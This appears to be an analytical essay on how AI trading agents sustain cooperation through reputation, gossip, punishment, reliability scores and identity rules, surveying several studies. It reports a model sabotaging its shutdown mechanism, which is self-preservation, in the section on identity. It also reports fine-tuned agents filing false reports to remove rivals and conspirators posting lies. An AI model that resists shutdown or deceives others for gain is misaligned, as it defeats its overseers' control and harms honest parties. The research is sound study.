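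*Deep reinforcement learning models the emergent dynamics of human cooperation* (McKee et al., 2021) did report cooperation in a clean-up game like the one described earlier. The agents took turns at the work, as groups of human players did. But the researchers had given the agents an intrinsic motivation to have a good reputation. Both experiments are useful for studying how reputation affects agents already motivated to have a good one, but neither shows selfish agents learning to seek a good reputation because it brings them more reward in the game.

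*The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why this is hard to learn. If a wholesaler's agent sends a valve today, the recipient's opinion of the agent improves, the recipient tells others, and weeks later a third wholesaler is slightly more generous to the agent. By then the agent has done many other things, and an ordinary trial-and-error method has to infer from very noisy changes in reward which action was responsible. The loss of the valve, however, lowers the reward immediately. Such methods therefore tend to end up treating everyone alike, often by giving almost nothing.

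In their method, the agent watches the other agents and fits a small model of each one. The model predicts how generously that agent treats someone with a given reputation and how it rates someone who has given a certain amount. The agent chains these models together to calculate how a small change in its own giving would affect what it receives. For example, suppose that giving 0.1 more would raise the agent's rating enough for its next partner to give 0.04 more. With b = 3 and c = 1, the agent gives up 0.1 and gains 0.12, so it should give more. It applies the same calculation to the ratings it gives, which can influence how others behave later.

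Lin and colleagues tested this with one learner and a fixed population of other agents. In the main test there were two others. One never gave anything, and the other gave more when its own reputation and its partner's were both high. The learner reached about 99 percent of the payoff from full cooperation, with no extra reward for being nice. Several standard methods, including one that scales rewards by reputation, learned to treat everyone the same. (That isn't always a mistake. In some populations, including some that follow leading-eight rules, treating everyone the same is the best reply, and the standard methods found it. The researchers had to pick populations where an agent needs to discriminate.)

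The result is weaker for indirect reciprocity. Pairs in the main test met repeatedly, so the learner could also benefit from direct repayment. When each pair met only once, the learner's payoff dropped to 79 percent of the reference. It still considered recipients' reputations when giving, but it rated everyone the same whatever they had done, which is a serious problem for a system that depends on ratings. With no further meetings, its ratings had far less effect on its own future rewards, so it had little reason to rate accurately.

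This learner also joined a population that already had rules, so it didn't have to invent any. Pires and colleagues come closer to inventing rules with a central learner that chooses the rule for a whole population. It picks from the 16 rules that the four yes-or-no answers allow, and is rewarded according to how much cooperation follows. The population consists of 100 agents that always help, never help, or help only those with good reputations, and that tend to copy whoever is doing well. The learner sees only a sample of recent interactions, not the agents' strategies.

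With a sample of one interaction, the learner did about as well as choosing rules at random. Larger samples, up to 1,000, generally helped, but even then the learner produced less cooperation than picking one cooperative rule at the start and keeping it. The study is work in progress, and one problem may be fixable. The population often gets stuck near universal defection, and the learner can then suffer from catastrophic forgetting, as the Classifier Norm Model may have done. For now, someone setting up a marketplace for agents would do better to take a rule from the theory than to train a system to find one. Asking a language model to make up the rule also looks risky. Pires and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models' judgments of this kind were often inconsistent and could undermine cooperation if a population adopted them.

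### Language models that gossip

Language models already learn about favours, grudges and reputations from their training text. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had them play a donation game over several generations and showed each agent its partners' recent behaviour. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became much more cooperative than groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o agents, but results for the same model varied a lot between runs. In *Beyond the Tragedy of the Commons*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) built RepuNet, in which agents keep explicit reputation scores, update them through encounters and gossip, and drop partners they distrust. Zhu and colleagues object that RepuNet includes some altruistic agents from the start, and that Vallinder and Hughes gave agents access to records that a decentralised market might not have.

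Their own system, ALIGN (Agentic Linguistic Gossip Network), removes both. Nine agents play the donation game with b = 5 and c = 1, so the threshold c/b is 0.2. Each possible pair meets once, for 36 encounters in total, and each agent decides four times whether to help. Only the recipient sees what the donor did. The recipient then posts a message that everyone can read, in one of five tones: praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism. Posting is free. The prompt describes the agent as self-interested, far-sighted and rational, and contains no instruction to cooperate or to look after its reputation. The standard version also specifies that the game continues indefinitely, with a discount factor of 0.99.

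The team tested eight models, with five runs for each condition. The table shows the percentage of decisions in which the donor helped. In the last two columns, recipients could post only a 0 or a 1 instead of a message.

| Model | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip, known last round | 0 or 1, no agreed meaning | 0 or 1, agreed meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0 | 100 | 0 | 82 | 100 |
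| o4-mini | 0 | 98 | 2 | 20 | 99 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0 | 73 | 0 | 3 | 56 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0 | 69 | 0 | 19 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0 | 94 | 0 | 87 | 100 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36 | 99 | 96 | 99 | 100 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0 | 94 | 54 | 10 | 81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 60 | 0 | 26 | 47 |

Gossip raised cooperation with every model, and for most of them the effect is far too large to be chance. The exact percentages are less certain. Gemini's 60 percent has a standard error of 22 points. Removing a passage that explained how to check for an equilibrium raised it to 91 percent, and removing the agents' written reflections raised it to 98 percent. The ranking of the eight models is mostly of historical interest, because all of them came out in 2024 or 2025 and their developers have since released successors.

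When the models knew which round was the last, cooperation collapsed in all four that the paper classes as reasoning models, as the theory predicts. Two of the chat models also stopped cooperating. The prompt may have contributed to this, because its explanation of equilibria tells agents in a game with a known end to reason backwards from the last round. The paper reports runs without that explanation only for the endless game.

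Whatever the cause, a purchasing agent that knows its operator will replace it on Friday may behave the same way.

Varying the discount factor better tests whether the agents weigh incentives. At 0.1, below the threshold, DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner never helped and o4-mini helped 1 percent of the time. At 0.5, above the threshold, they helped 80 and 97 percent of the time, respectively. In its stated reasons, the DeepSeek model compared what it would give up by helping with the discounted loss from a bad reputation.

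Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are more sensitive to incentives than chat models, not less cooperative, as some earlier work had suggested. The evidence comes mostly from those two models. Kimi-K2-Instruct still helped 52 percent of the time at a discount factor of 0.1. However, "Instruct" usually labels models that answer without reasoning at length, so Kimi and the Qwen model may be in the wrong group. The cleanest comparison is between DeepSeek-V3.1's two modes, since both use the same underlying model. The modes behaved almost identically with gossip, without it, and when the end was known. They differed at a discount factor of 0.1, where the chat mode still helped 27 percent of the time.

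GPT-4o Mini kept helping almost regardless of the discount factor or the end of the game. The paper calls this irrational, though one might prefer such an agent as a trading partner. Without gossip it helped only 36 percent of the time, so it wasn't simply generous. Its behaviour looks a little like internalisation, but it may just have failed to work out when its reputation stopped mattering, and a successor that reasons better might not make that mistake.

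### Ratings, conspirators and customers

According to the paper, the results with 0 and 1 show that a binary signal can't fully replace gossip in words. The first of those two columns strongly supports this. When nobody had said what the digits meant, o4-mini's cooperation fell from 98 to 20 percent, and it wrote in one explanation that signals without an agreed meaning couldn't enforce anything. But once everyone knew that 1 was approval and 0 was a warning, four models cooperated at least 99 percent of the time. The other four cooperated 13 to 33 points less than they did with words, but with so few runs, each of those differences could easily be chance. Words seem to help mainly because everyone already knows what they mean. A marketplace that publishes a simple rating and explains it clearly may get most of the benefit of words.

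The agents also have to cope with outsiders who exploit the system. When the team added an agent that always refused and never posted anything, the others helped it less and less as reports about it accumulated. In a harder test, the team added two conspirators who refused everyone, praised each other and posted false criticism of the honest agents. With most models, the honest agents still earned more on average than the conspirators. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to agents checking public reports against their own experience. However, the gap between the two groups can be positive even if the conspirators did a great deal of damage to everyone. The test also had only two liars, and false reports are a much bigger problem when more agents have something to gain from them.

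The experiment closest to the valve trade is a market with six sellers and six buyers. A seller chooses high or low quality, and high quality costs the seller 1 more. A buyer can order a customised product for 3, a standard one for 1, or nothing. Customised products are worth ordering only from a seller the buyer trusts. Afterwards, the buyer posts a public review.

With DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner, reviews raised the share of high-quality products from 11 to 99 percent and the share of customised orders from 8 to 95 percent. Both sellers and buyers earned far more. Other models responded less, and o4-mini's sellers hardly changed, because they already chose high quality 82 percent of the time without reviews.

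Buyers earned more with reviews under all eight models. Sellers earned less under four of them, although three of those drops are small enough to be noise. With Kimi-K2-Instruct, for example, sellers chose high quality 99 percent of the time, but buyers placed customised orders only 38 percent of the time. An honest seller earns 2 from a customised order and nothing from a standard one, so these sellers averaged 0.76, compared with 1.05 when there were no reviews and they mostly sold junk. Klein and Leffler's argument about price applies here too. Because of the reviews, everyone knew which sellers were honest, but buyers didn't place enough customised orders to make honesty pay.

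## Getting violations reported and punished honestly

Punishing someone by refusing a favour is easy, but most other punishments burden the punisher. If the factory's engineer takes the lying supplier to court, her company pays the lawyers, while every other factory gets a more careful supplier without paying anything. Each factory would therefore prefer that another one sue. Economists call leaving others to punish violators *second-order free riding*.

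Researchers study it with the *public goods game*. In a common version, four players each get 20 tokens per round and decide how many to put into a shared pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to every player, so a player who contributes a token loses 0.6 tokens, while the group receives 1.6 in total. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends the round with 32 tokens. If one player contributes nothing and the rest contribute everything, the free rider ends with 44 and the others with 24 each.

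Suppose players can pay 1 token to take 3 away from someone else. Free riding gains a player 12 tokens per round, so it becomes a loss if others spend five tokens to take away 15. If one player pays all five and the free rider contributes 20 tokens in the next round, each of the other three receives 8 tokens more than before. The punisher is 3 tokens better off after costs, but the two players who did nothing are each 8 better off. In the last round, punishing only loses tokens, because the free rider has no later round in which to contribute more. Purely self-interested players would leave the punishing to each other, and free riding would go unpunished.

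### People punish anyway

People do better than this. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter reported the best-known experiment in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000). According to *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026), which adapts their game for language models, people's contributions fell over time when nobody could punish and stayed high when participants could punish one another.

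Punishment raises contributions substantially. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) uses human figures from a later experiment by Fehr and Gächter and from one by Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008). In the final round, people contributed an average of 3.0 tokens without punishment and 15.2 with it. Among 96 participants in St. Gallen, Switzerland, who couldn't punish, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round.

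Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) let people choose between a group whose members could reward and punish each other and a group with no sanctions. Participants preferred the group without sanctions at first, but by the end 93 percent had chosen the group with sanctions, where they used punishment more often than rewards.

Herrmann and his co-authors found a darker pattern. In some societies, participants also punished the people who contributed *most*. A common explanation is revenge, since free riders who have lost tokens can strike back at the cooperators they hold responsible. This weakens punishment even when free riders still suffer more than anyone else. If a free rider loses 15 tokens to punishment and a full contributor loses 5, contributing saves only 10 tokens of punishment, which is less than the 12 that free riding gains. (Punishment can also enforce a harmful norm, which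 is a separate problem.)

### What language models do with the power to punish

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted the game of Gürerk and his co-authors for language models. Seven agents played 15 rounds. In each round, an agent first joined either the group with sanctions or the one without, then contributed up to 20 tokens to its group's pot. In the group with sanctions, it could then spend tokens to reward or punish other members. A reward cost 1 token and gave the recipient 1, while a punishment cost 1 and took away 3. The agents couldn't talk, and their identifiers changed every round. The prompt gave them no goal.

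In the table, free riders are agents that contributed 5 tokens or fewer. The human figure for choosing sanctions comes from the final periods, while the models' figures are averages over the whole game.

| Players | Average contribution | Chose group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Free riders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 18.3 | 93% | 1.66 | near 0 by the end |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 | 0% |
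| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 7% |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 69% |

The o1 and o3-mini models are *reasoning models*, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. All of them contributed less than the four conventional models. (All of these models are old by the standards of 2026.)

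Every model rewarded more often than it punished. Piedrahita and colleagues wonder whether the models understand deterrence or just favor positive interactions. But agents can also deter free riders by withholding rewards. In a group of seven, an agent that contributes nothing instead of 20 tokens keeps about 15 more for itself. If the other six each stopped giving it their usual 3-token reward, it would lose 18. Rewards also leave the group's total unchanged because they only move tokens between members, while each token spent on punishment destroys four.

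That difference shows up in what the agents earned. The o3-mini agents on high effort contributed 12.6 tokens on average, which would have earned each agent about 47.5 tokens per round without punishment. They earned 37, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. The shortfall from 47.5 implies between two and three tokens of punishment per agent per round. This was a single run, but it shows that a group can lose more by enforcing cooperation than it gains from cooperating.

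Teo tested a different set of models, six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, in the four-player game described earlier. Punishment lowered the models' contributions at every size, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens, whereas it adds about 12 tokens to people's final-round contributions.

This is partly because the models had less room to improve. Without punishment, they contributed 8 to 16 tokens in the last round, whereas people had dropped to 3. But the largest model contributed only 8, so it had plenty of room to improve, and punishment didn't help it either.

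Some of the models also punished the wrong agents. At three of the six sizes, agents that contributed more received more punishment. The agents weren't retaliating, because being punished in one round had almost no relation to punishing in the next. At two of those sizes, the pattern had already appeared in the first round. The largest model instead punished low contributors. Teo warns that the pattern needs replication because it varied a lot with model size and prompt wording.

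The prompts may also have contributed to the result. None of the contribution prompts that Teo prints mentions that punishment will follow. If the groups with punishment received the same prompts, a model had no warning before its first decision, and afterwards its only sign of punishment was, at most, lower earnings than expected. People in these experiments know the rules. The result is therefore weak evidence that language models ignore a threat of punishment they have been told about.

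By contrast, *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* reports that explicit punishment does produce cooperative norms. It uses the diner's dilemma, in which people who split a restaurant bill equally are each tempted to order something expensive. But its agents followed strategies from an older mathematical model by Boyd and Richerson. The study is therefore better evidence that punishment works once agents use it than that language models will choose to punish when doing so lowers their own payoff.

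### Do reasoning models free-ride, or follow incentives?

Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that the ability to reason pushes models towards strategies that benefit the individual and harm the group. The o1 models fit this conclusion well. In one explanation, o1-mini wrote that the group without sanctions had no way to enforce cooperation, so free-riding was the best strategy for personal gain.

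The comparison between o3-mini's settings doesn't fit, since the same model contributed more tokens when it reasoned longer (9.3, 11.1 and 12.6). The last figure comes from one run, so the trend is only suggestive. Still, the gap between o1-mini and Llama could be due to some other difference in their training.

Zhu and colleagues concluded from their gossip experiments that reasoning models follow incentives. This would explain o1-mini's behaviour without assuming that reasoning makes models selfish in general. In that experiment, identifiers changed every round, so no agent could build a reputation, and free riders in the group without sanctions faced no punishment.

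It doesn't explain o3-mini on low effort. That model kept contributing about 10 tokens whatever happened, though it chose the group without sanctions more than half the time, where contributing nothing usually earns the most. Piedrahita and colleagues describe this as rigid rule-following, which is neither selfish reasoning nor a response to incentives. When they varied the game's parameters, o1-mini still defected. It may ignore incentives, or none of the changes may have made contributing worthwhile.

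Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tests sensitivity to incentives more directly. In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects. Normally, both get nothing if the offer is rejected. Bin Tareaf instead gave the responder 40 points for rejecting, and presented fixed offers from 10 to 50. To maximize points, a responder should reject anything below 40 and accept anything above it. Only one of the twelve models switched from rejecting to accepting at 40, and it was the only one trained to reason. Two others moved their threshold in the wrong direction. This supports Zhu and colleagues, though one model can't show what reasoning models do in general.

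The two sides also gave their agents different instructions. Zhu and colleagues told theirs to be self-interested, whereas Piedrahita and colleagues gave theirs no goal, so they measured what each model does by default. An explicit goal can have a large effect. When *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* told agents to maximise their final earnings, contributions fell to nearly zero.

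A company will normally give its purchasing agent a goal, so the behaviour of goal-directed agents matters more for the valve trade. If Zhu and colleagues are right, a well-designed penalty should work better as models get better at reasoning, but those models will also be better at noticing when nobody will enforce it. One could test this by rerunning the game of Piedrahita and colleagues with fixed identifiers and a stated goal, and raising the penalty step by step. Reasoning models that follow incentives should start contributing roughly when the expected penalty exceeds the gain from free riding.

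### Giving someone the job

Second-order free riding is possible because no one in particular is responsible for punishing. Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, gave that responsibility to one of five agents, the manager, in a 20-round public goods game. The manager sees what everyone contributed and can spend up to 10 tokens per round on punishments, each of which takes away 3 tokens. The manager still pays for these punishments out of its own earnings.

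Grok 3 cooperated 16 percent of the time without a manager and 100 percent of the time with one. But in this comparison only the groups with a manager could talk, so most of the improvement may have come from conversation. In another of the paper's experiments, talking alone raised Grok's cooperation from 4.5 to 95 percent. Qwen Plus cooperated 62 percent of the time with talking alone and between 56 and 76 percent of the time with a manager as well.

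A better comparison uses groups that mixed five different models, all of which could talk. With an elected manager, every mix cooperated at least 99 percent of the time. Without one, cooperation dropped by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in each mix that included Qwen, and by only half a point in the mix that didn't. So a manager does seem to help when the group contains an agent that tends to free-ride. (The paper counts any contribution above zero as cooperation, so an agent that gave a single token would pass.)

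Agents also offered each other private favours to win or keep the job. Five of the six models did so when Seyedin and colleagues added a salary of 5 tokens per round, compared with two when the job was unpaid.

Alechina, Halpern and colleagues propose paying every agent that monitors the others. Their system uses *scrip*, a currency valid only inside the system. An agent needs scrip to use the service and earns it by checking other agents' conduct for violations. In a valve marketplace, for example, a seller might have to check a few rivals' certificates before it could post another listing. Fees for using the service fund these payments, so the system doesn't depend on fines, which may be impossible to collect from agents that can leave and come back under another name. Alechina and colleagues show that in some cases monitoring can be perfect, and in equilibrium nobody violates the norm.

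Paying agents for reports can tempt them to report violations that never happened. If a report can get a competitor banned, an agent has a reason to report falsely even without payment.

### False accusations

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied this temptation in three simulated environments. Marketing agents competed for votes from simulated social media users, chatbots competed to give the better answer, and fishing companies shared a lake. The prompts contained the norms, such as no deceptive product claims, and instructions to report violations. In the simplest version, the system immediately removed any agent that another agent reported, which then earned nothing for the rest of the 15 rounds.

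Half the agents in each simulation were bad. In the main experiment, the researchers made them bad by fine-tuning a model on harmful advice and insecure code unrelated to marketing or fishing. They trained the good agents on sound advice and secure code, so both kinds had the same amount of extra training.

The bad agents broke more norms, as earlier work on this kind of training would suggest. They also filed many false reports in the marketing and chatbot environments, although nobody had told them to misuse the system. Some wrote down their reasons, including a marketing agent that planned to report another because the other agent's post about a speaker might be taking away customers. As a result, the system removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. The result was similar with a second model.

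In the fishing environment, the bad agents' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt think these agents were reporting strategically. A marketing agent benefits from removing any rival, but a fishing company benefits most from removing companies that overfish, which are also the ones breaking the norms.

In early trials, the chatbots hardly ever thought about reporting, even when an opponent had clearly broken a norm, so the team told all of them to consider both how to climb the leaderboard and whether their last opponent deserved a report. Pairing these instructions may have given the chatbots the idea of misusing reports, though the marketing agents misused them without any such leaderboard hint.

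One remedy is to check each report before acting on it. Ye and Steinhardt used a very small language model as the checker, because a large one would be too expensive at scale. This helped in every setting, but a liar could keep filing reports without penalty. They then tried removing any agent whose report failed the check. This works well against agents that constantly file false reports, but it also removes honest agents that make a mistake or that the checker wrongly contradicts. It also worsens second-order free riding, since an honest agent now risks removal by reporting and gains little from it.

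### Weighing a report by who made it

Their better remedy gives each agent a *reliability score*, an estimate of how likely its reports are to be true. If v of an agent's reports have passed the check and f have failed, the basic version of the score is

reliability = (2 + v) / (3 + v + f).

A new agent therefore starts with a score of 2/3, or 0.67. Each report adds the reporter's score to a running total of suspicion against the accused. The system checks the accused only when the total reaches 0.67, then updates the scores of everyone who contributed and resets the total.

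A liar can get around the basic version by mixing lies with true reports. It can keep its score at 0.67 forever if it files two true reports for every false one. Ye and Steinhardt therefore made each false report cost more than the one before. The first counts as 3 failures, the second as 6 and the third as 9:

reliability = (2 + v) / (3 + v + 3 × (1 + 2 + … + f)).

The table shows the score of an agent that has filed only false reports and the number of true reports it would need to get back to 0.67.

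| False reports | Basic score | True reports needed | Escalating score | True reports needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.33 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 4 | 0.17 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 6 | 0.10 | 36 |

Suppose a valve marketplace uses the escalating version, and Bell, a new seller, falsely reports its rival Ames for forging a certificate. Bell's score of 0.67 is just enough to trigger a check. The checker finds nothing wrong, and Bell's score drops to 0.33. Bell then reports Ames again, but the suspicion against Ames is only 0.33, so the marketplace doesn't check Ames. Next Cole, which has filed five true reports and no false ones, also reports Ames. Cole's score of 7/8, or 0.88, raises the total to 1.21, and the marketplace checks Ames. If Ames has forged a certificate this time, the marketplace removes Ames, and both Bell and Cole get credit for a true report.

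After its first false report, Bell can still trigger a check on its own by reporting Ames twice, because suspicion adds up across reports. If each failed check counts as one false report, Bell needs four reports for the next check and seven for the one after that. The system slows down a persistent liar and avoids most of the work of checking its claims, but Ames still depends on the checker getting it right.

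The escalating score sharply limits how many false reports an agent can mix in with true ones. Out of 300 reports, an agent could make 100 false ones under the basic score without its score ever falling below 0.67, but only 9 under the escalating score.

The next table compares the methods when the bad agents are the fine-tuned ones. A score of 1 means the system does no better than removing agents at random, and higher scores are better.

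| Method | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove anyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Check each report | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Check, and remove false reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Basic reliability score | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Escalating reliability score | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

Ye and Steinhardt also tested agents with prompts that told them to win at all costs or to misuse reports. The escalating score came first or second in eleven of the twelve combinations of environment and type of bad agent. Removing false reporters did best when the prompt told agents to misuse reports. A platform that doesn't know what kind of agents it will face should therefore prefer the escalating score. Small differences in these results mean little, however, because the same escalating method scored 2.76 in the marketing environment over eight runs and 3.40 in a separate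 test with four runs.

The system limits the damage from false reports by ignoring unreliable agents, but these results don't show that the penalties deter false reports. The agents weren't told whether their reports had passed the check, so a liar couldn't know that its credibility was falling. The experiments didn't test whether an agent that knew about the score would stop lying.

Escalation also has a drawback that 15 rounds are too few to reveal. Ye and Steinhardt prove that the score of any agent whose reports are false at a constant rate eventually falls to zero, however low the rate. They have liars in mind, but the formula penalizes honest mistakes equally. An honest inspector that is wrong 5 percent of the time has a score of 0.68 after 100 reports, 0.54 after 200 and 0.20 after 1,000. A marketplace that runs for years would eventually ignore its most active honest reporters unless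 it let old mistakes expire.

### Light penalties first

Penalties that start small and grow have a long history outside computing. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had shared fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems for generations. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she listed *graduated sanctions* among the features that lasting arrangements had in common. A first offence typically brings a small penalty, and serious or repeated offences bring larger ones. A light first penalty makes sense when people sometimes break rules by accident, because it warns them without driving them out of a group that needs them.

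Ye and Steinhardt's system applies this principle only to accusers. A false reporter first loses some influence, then more, but never loses its place. An agent that breaks any other norm loses everything the first time the checker confirms a report. In the valve marketplace, a seller that mistyped one pressure rating could face the same penalty as one that had forged certificates for years.

The researchers suggest milder penalties for future work, such as temporary suspension or showing an agent's posts to fewer users. These would do less harm when the checker is wrong, but they also weaken the incentive to comply. If a forged certificate earns a seller 10,000 and the first penalty is a one-week suspension that costs it 2,000 in sales, the first forgery is profitable even if the marketplace always detects it. A graduated system therefore relies on the threat of heavier penalties for repeat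 offenses, and a seller can avoid these if it can return under a new name.

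## Keeping a record attached to the agent that earned it

Someone with a bad reputation can shed it by returning under a new identity, which researchers call *whitewashing*. This undermines most of the penalties described so far. For example, a seller that has lost credibility under Ye and Steinhardt's escalating score can get it back at once by registering under another name, without filing any true reports. Similarly, a victim can't take a seller to court if nobody can trace it.

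A bad reputation therefore never hurts a seller more than starting again under a new name would. If new names are free, reputation can deter sellers only if they lose something else by starting again.

### What newcomers have to pay

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models a large population whose members meet in random pairs. Two players who cooperate earn 1 each, and two who cheat earn nothing. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 2 and the victim loses 1. After every round, a fraction α of the players leaves for good and newcomers replace them. Everyone can look up the history of any name.

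If names are permanent, players can make cheating unprofitable by cooperating with everyone except those who misbehaved in the previous round. This fails when players can change names freely, because a player can cheat, earn 1 more than by cooperating, and return as a newcomer whom everybody trusts.

The community can prevent this by making newcomers pay *dues*. Newcomers cooperate with veterans, but veterans cheat them in a fraction q of these meetings. A newcomer then expects 1 − 2q(1 − α) in its first round, and a veteran expects 1 + αq, so being new costs q(2 − α). A cheat who changes names suffers this loss only if it is still in the game next round, which has probability 1 − α. Leaving aside mistakes, dues deter cheating if

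(1 − α) × q × (2 − α) ≥ 1.

If a tenth of the players leave each round, q must be at least 0.585. The table compares a veteran who stays honest with one who cheats another veteran and returns under a new name. The total accounts for the 10 percent chance that a player leaves before the next round.

| Treatment of newcomers | Choice | This round | Next round | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
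| Trusted | Stay honest | 1 | 1 | 1.90 |
| Trusted | Cheat and return | 2 | 1 | 2.90 |
| Pay dues | Stay honest | 1 | 1.06 | 1.95 |
| Pay dues | Cheat and return | 2 | −0.05 | 1.95 |

The dues are just large enough to make cheating unprofitable, but they fall mostly on real newcomers, who have done nothing wrong. They also reduce the average payoff by about 5 percent, because a cheated newcomer loses more than the veteran gains. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other arrangement does noticeably better in a large population that makes occasional mistakes. For example, distrusting newcomers only after a round in which somebody cheated would help little, because in a large population somebody cheats by accident almost every round.

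Dues of this kind also have a limit. Even if veterans cheated newcomers every time, a seller returning under a new name would lose only 1.71 in this example. A seller who could gain 5 by cheating on an unusually large deal would still cheat unless the dues lasted several rounds.

In real markets, dues take other forms. Friedman and Resnick mention that new sellers on eBay may have to accept lower prices, and that when strangers trade Magic cards, the trader without a reputation sends their cards first. A new valve agent might have to ship before it gets paid.

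An entry fee would also discourage whitewashing without anyone having to cheat newcomers. However, a fee high enough to deter rich cheats may exclude honest people who can't afford it. Friedman and Resnick prefer *once-in-a-lifetime identifiers*. An intermediary checks each applicant's identity and certifies one pseudonym per person for each marketplace, using a cryptographic method that hides the pseudonym from the intermediary. People could still use throwaway names, but others would have good reason to refuse to deal with anyone who did.

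### One seller with two hundred customers

Someone who can create new names freely can also use many at once. Suppose Bell, the wholesaler that filed false reports earlier, opens 200 buyer accounts and uses them all to praise its valves. The computer scientist John Douceur named this the *Sybil attack* in 2002. He argued that without a central authority to vouch for identities, a system can rule out such attacks only under unrealistic assumptions. A system could require every account to prove it has its own computing power, for instance, but an attacker with more hardware than other users can pass that test for several accounts.

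AI makes the fake customers much easier to produce. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, reckon that starting another copy of a language model is millions of times easier than stealing a person's identity or setting up a fake company. (The same accounts could also file false complaints against Bell's rivals, who would appear to have many independent accusers.)

One defence works without identifying the fakes. *AgentValve* (2026) proposes a payment system for AI agents that uses a network in which agents extend limited amounts of trust to one another. According to the paper, fake identities can't increase the trust that honest agents extend to the part of the network where the fakes are. Suppose honest agents are willing to risk 500 dollars in total on Bell and its accounts. The whole group gets at most 500 dollars of trust, however much the accounts vouch for each other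 and whether there are 200 of them or 20,000. However, an honest newcomer whom nobody knows gets no trust either.

### Model, instance, configuration or principal

An intermediary that issues one identifier per applicant has to recognise a returning applicant. People have passports and companies have registration numbers, but it isn't obvious what counts as the same AI agent. A record could attach to the *model*, which thousands of customers may share; to an *instance*, one running copy with its own memory; to a *configuration*, a particular version of the model with its instructions and tools; or to the principal.

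A record helps buyers predict an agent's conduct if it is attached to whatever produces that conduct, and it deters misconduct if the party that could prevent the misconduct loses when the record gets worse. These two purposes can require attaching the record to different things.

Suppose 3,000 wholesalers each use a copy of the same model, and one tells its copy to lie for a gain of 10,000. If the record attaches to the model, buyers trust all 3,000 wholesalers a little less. Even if this costs the wholesalers 6 million in total, the liar's share is only 2,000, so it still gains 8,000. A shared record does put pressure on the developer, which may lose customers and can retrain the model.

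Attaching the record to the instance is worse, because an instance may exist for only a few minutes. Arbel and colleagues explain the difficulty with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna for what Betty did won't deter Betty. If both twins are satisfied whenever either gets what she wants, punishing only one fails even if she is the guilty one, and Anna may willingly confess to protect Betty. Copies that all pursue one wholesaler's profit resemble the second pair. The wholesaler could let a disposable copy tell the lie and take the blame while the other copies keep trading. The record should therefore attach at least to the principal.

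Experiments can test whether a model treats its copies as interchangeable. Arbel and colleagues cite an experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the prompt described the running copy as the only one. This suggests that some models are less averse to losing one copy when others survive, though changing a prompt is a crude test of a model's preferences.

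Suppose the valve agent has completed 400 honest deals when its developer updates the model. The agent keeps its name, but its old ratings describe a model that is no longer in use. A buyer who wants to predict how the next deal will go needs a separate record for each configuration.

But if every new configuration starts with an empty record, each update makes the wholesaler a newcomer again. In the example with dues, this costs 1.11, slightly more than a round of honest trade earns. Wholesalers would put off updates, including ones that fix dangerous faults, and a cheat could escape its bad record by changing one line of its instructions. It seems better to keep one continuous record for the principal and mark on it when the configuration changed, so that buyers can give older ratings less weight. Then nobody has to decide how many parts of an agent can be replaced before it becomes a different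 agent, a problem Arbel and colleagues compare to the ship of Theseus.

**New owners.** If Ames sells its purchasing agent to Bell, Bell can instruct the same model, under the same name, to call uncertified valves certified. The ratings the agent earned under Ames are then poor evidence of what it will do, because its honesty depended partly on Ames's instructions and supervision. This is a reason to leave the record with Ames, but companies often sell their names, and the practice has a benefit.

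### Selling a good name

*What's in a Name?* (1999), by the economist Steven Tadelis, treats a firm's name as an asset its owner can sell. As Friedman and Resnick summarise the model, owners differ in skill, and skilled owners may sell their names to less skilled ones. Customers then learn less from a good name than they otherwise would, but they still learn something.

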